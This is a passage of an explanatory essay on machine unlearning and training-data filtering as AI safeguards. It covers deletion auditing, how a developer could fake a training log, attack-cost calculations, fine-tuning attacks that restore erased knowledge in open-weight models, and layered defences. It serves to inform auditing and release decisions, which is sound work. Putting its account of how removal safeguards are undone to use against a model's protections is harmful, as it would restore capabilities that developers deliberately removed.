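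However, the certificate applies to a list of records. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes one exact method, in which the developer divides the data into parts, trains a separate network on each and combines their answers. Deleting a record then requires retraining only one network. But if 1,000 griffin pictures are scattered at random among 20 parts, every part will almost certainly contain some, so the developer has to retrain all 20 networks. The developer also has to decide what belongs on the list. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a list for Spiderman should include photographs of people in Halloween costumes.

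The proofs are also hard to apply to large models. Hsu and colleagues note that the proofs assume training leads to a single best model or a single stable range of models, which may not be true of complex networks. Bogen and colleagues add that researchers developed nearly all such methods for classifiers, and that these don't transfer directly to generative models.

An unlearned model can retain traces of the forgotten data even when it closely matches a model retrained without that data. Hsu and colleagues made tiny changes to pictures that image classifiers had unlearned. For more than 7% of the forgotten pictures in one collection, the unlearned model still tended to recognise altered versions that a retrained model did not. Two models retrained with different random settings would also disagree on some altered pictures, but an excess of correct answers from the unlearned model suggests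 that it still holds something about the originals.

### Checking that a deletion happened

Thudi and colleagues argue that nobody can verify a deletion by inspecting the weights, because the same weights can result from training with or without the deleted record. Each training step moves the weights by the average effect of a batch of examples. Two examples that would move a weight by 3 and 5 have the same average effect as two others that would move it by 2 and 6. A dishonest developer can therefore look for substitute batches that leave out the deleted record but produce almost the same steps, and then present a false training log. A checker who reruns the steps has to accept small differences, because the same calculation gives slightly different results on different processors. The developer can then leave the model unchanged and still claim to have deleted the record.

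They conclude that an auditor can check only the process. They suggest using verifiable computation, in which a computer produces evidence that it ran a particular program correctly.

Their argument is about individual records. Faking the absence of a whole concept is probably harder, because the substitute pictures would have to teach the model to draw griffins without showing one. Outsiders can't prove that a deletion succeeded, though they can prove that it failed, for instance by fine-tuning the model and recovering facts that the fine-tuning data did not contain.

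*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) proposes judging removal by whether a model's outputs are statistically independent of the removed information. Outsiders rarely have a retrained model for comparison, and this test doesn't require one. It is a reasonable check for a closed model, but a model could pass it and still relearn the concept quickly.

A developer may also lack the information needed to delete something correctly. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, studied methods that receive only the trained model and the examples to forget. Suppose a model stores only the age of the youngest museum visitor who paid full price. In one dataset the paying visitors are 18, 19 and 40, and in another they are 18, 35 and 40, so both produce a model that stores 18. If the 18-year-old asks for deletion, the model should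 then store 19 for the first dataset and 35 for the second. The unlearning program gets the same model and the same request in both cases, so it can't be right in both.

Similar cases provably exist for several standard learning methods and, once the dataset is large enough, for any class of concepts with a finite teaching dimension, which is the number of examples a teacher needs to teach the hardest concept in the class. If a few examples determine the model, the rest of the data can change without changing the model.

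The model could store extra information in advance. To handle the deletion of any five museum visitors, it would have to store roughly the next five ages as well. In general, the information required grows in proportion to the number of deletions the model has to support. This is awkward when the purpose of deletion is privacy, because the model has to store more personal data to support later deletions.

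Developers who still have their training data can avoid this problem, but someone who has only downloaded a model can't. The result also concerns guarantees that hold for every dataset and every request, so gradient ascent, which can work without the retained data, might still erase griffins from a particular generator.

Even after a perfect and fully audited deletion, a model could relearn the concept from as few examples as a model never trained on it would need. About 20 paintings were enough to teach a painter's style, so deletion does little to prevent imitations.

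### Putting a number on difficulty

Creţu and colleagues express a minimum cost as a condition on time:

t₁ + t₂ × Q_α ≥ t_max

Here t₁ is the time it takes to adapt the model, for example by fine-tuning, and it is zero for someone who only writes prompts. The time to generate and check one picture is t₂. Q_α is the number of attempts needed to succeed at least once with probability α, and t_max is the time the developer promises. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

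1 − (1 − r)^n

With r at 20%, a user needs 14 attempts for at least a 95% chance, since the chance is 94.5% after 13 attempts and 95.6% after 14. The table is based on ten seconds per picture.

| Success rate per attempt | Attempts for a 95% chance | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 2 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 50 minutes |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 8 hours |
| One in a million | 3 million | 347 days |

The erasures that Weng and colleagues tested left ordinary objects in 15.0% to 26.5% of pictures, so a user would need only 10 to 19 attempts to get the object. Renting 100 processors would cut the 347 days in the last row to three and a half days, so money or total computation is a better measure than time.

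Verifying a low success rate also takes many attempts. If an auditor makes n attempts and all of them fail, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that a user needs at least n attempts for a 95% chance of success. Creţu and colleagues suggest that a developer might set t_max at, for example, 20 years, which is enough time for 63 million attempts at ten seconds each. To support that promise by sampling alone, the auditor would have to make 63 million attempts without a success, as many as an attacker is supposed to need.

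An attacker will also choose the fastest route. Suppose that prompts alone would take 347 days, but an hour of fine-tuning raises the success rate to 20%. The attack then takes an hour and two minutes. Creţu and colleagues therefore argue that the developer of a closed model should make the number of attempts needed very large, while the developer of an open-weight model should make adaptation take about as much effort as training from scratch. Current methods are far from the second goal. Even Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed model caught up on medical papers with about 0.01% as much text as its original training used.

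### What an auditor has to fix

Before testing a promise about how much effort it takes to recover a removed concept, an auditor has to decide which examples the testers may use and whether collecting them counts as part of that effort. Failed runs should count, because people rarely find the best settings on the first try. The auditor also has to specify whether testers can only send prompts, can use the developer's fine-tuning service or have the weights. Finally, the auditor has to set a target score on a named test, because a model's performance can catch up on medical papers and still be poor on medical questions.

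A usable statement might be that testers with the weights, 100 medical papers and $100 of computation did not bring the filtered model within ten points of the unfiltered reference model on a given exam. This describes the result of a test, and it becomes a guarantee only if no other method within the same limits would succeed.

Testing known methods can't establish that, because a failed attempt may only mean that the testers chose a poor method. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks than theirs probably exist. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that even removing all the information does not by itself guarantee slow relearning. A guarantee therefore also needs limits on how people can retrain the model, and it must hold for the fastest method within those limits.

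Cryptographers also rely on many codes that nobody has proved secure, but usually only after experts have spent years trying to break them. Concept erasure has a much worse record, since new attacks have repeatedly defeated methods that withstood older ones.

### Filtering as one layer

O'Brien and colleagues call filtering a promising layer of defence, but Maiwald and colleagues conclude that it is not durable. These conclusions are easier to reconcile than they look because O'Brien and colleagues mainly compare filtering with earlier safeguards, while Maiwald and colleagues judge it against the resources an attacker could have. Maiwald and colleagues do accept, however, that suitable data may be unavailable and that some people don't know how to fine-tune a language model.

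Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with unlearning, and found that filtering's advantage over RMU in resisting fine-tuning grew with model size. That is a good reason to choose filtering over RMU, but RMU is so easy to undo that outperforming it doesn't show that filtering is enough. For a decision about releasing a model, how much fine-tuning it takes to undo the filtering matters more than how filtering compares with RMU, and on that question the evidence favours Maiwald and colleagues wherever good training data are public.

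A weak safeguard can still be worth adding to others. If two safeguards each fail against one attacker in ten, and they fail independently, both fail against only one in a hundred. But the failures may not be independent, because someone who can fine-tune a model may be able to defeat several safeguards at once, as in the combined attack that overcame all of O'Brien and colleagues' defences.

Layered defenses work better in a closed model, where the developer controls the whole system. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training a model without a sensitive subject and connecting it to a database on that subject only for trusted users. Filtered models can still use information given in the prompt, which is a weakness in an open-weight release but would let this model answer trusted users from the database.

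What a developer can promise also depends on what they want to remove. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. They cite two studies in which models trained without toxic text, and then given safety training, were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts than models trained on unfiltered text. A promise about removing medical knowledge therefore shouldn't be taken as evidence that the same method can remove a general tendency.

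Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, are more sceptical of unlearning as a safety measure. They consider privacy its most viable use, because a privacy request usually concerns specific records. Safety developers want to remove an ability, which a model may rebuild from harmless knowledge it retains. They also warn that a model that no longer understands security flaws may fail to recognise and avoid them. Unlearning methods developed since then resist relearning better, but a model may still rebuild an erased ability from what it retains. This is a greater problem for broad skills than for isolated facts.

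Bogen and colleagues likewise conclude that unlearning is not a general-purpose solution. Developers can add filters that block unwanted outputs, but a filter has to recognise Spiderman to block him, so the complete system still contains the concept. Developers also cannot control what people do with harmless-looking outputs. The researchers recommend that courts and regulators expect imperfect results and ask whether a developer made a reasonable effort. That standard is sensible for copyright complaints, where a court can order a remedy after a failure, but it is less reassuring when one failure could do serious harm.

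### Releases that nobody can take back

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't recall every copy. Publishers of anonymised data have the same problem. Netflix could not recall every copy of the ratings it had published, and any public film review could become a clue to a subscriber's identity. A developer who releases weights likewise has to consider datasets that don't exist yet, better fine-tuning methods and cheaper processors.

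Dwork distinguishes between publishing a cleaned dataset and answering questions about the data one at a time with added noise. She reports much stronger results for answering questions, possibly because a published dataset has to be useful for purposes that nobody has specified yet. Closed models have a similar advantage over open-weight ones. A limit of 14 or 14 million attempts is useful only if somebody can enforce it, and the developer of a closed model can count attempts, block a suspicious user and change a filter after somebody finds a way around it.

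After a concept is erased, the information may still be in the model, and a later technique could reveal it, as can happen with anonymised records. If the concept was withheld from the training data instead, better techniques can't extract it, so people have to infer it from what the model did learn or supply it themselves. This is an advantage of filtering when a release can't be revoked, but it shrinks for every copy of the model at once if somebody publishes a good set of training examples for the concept.
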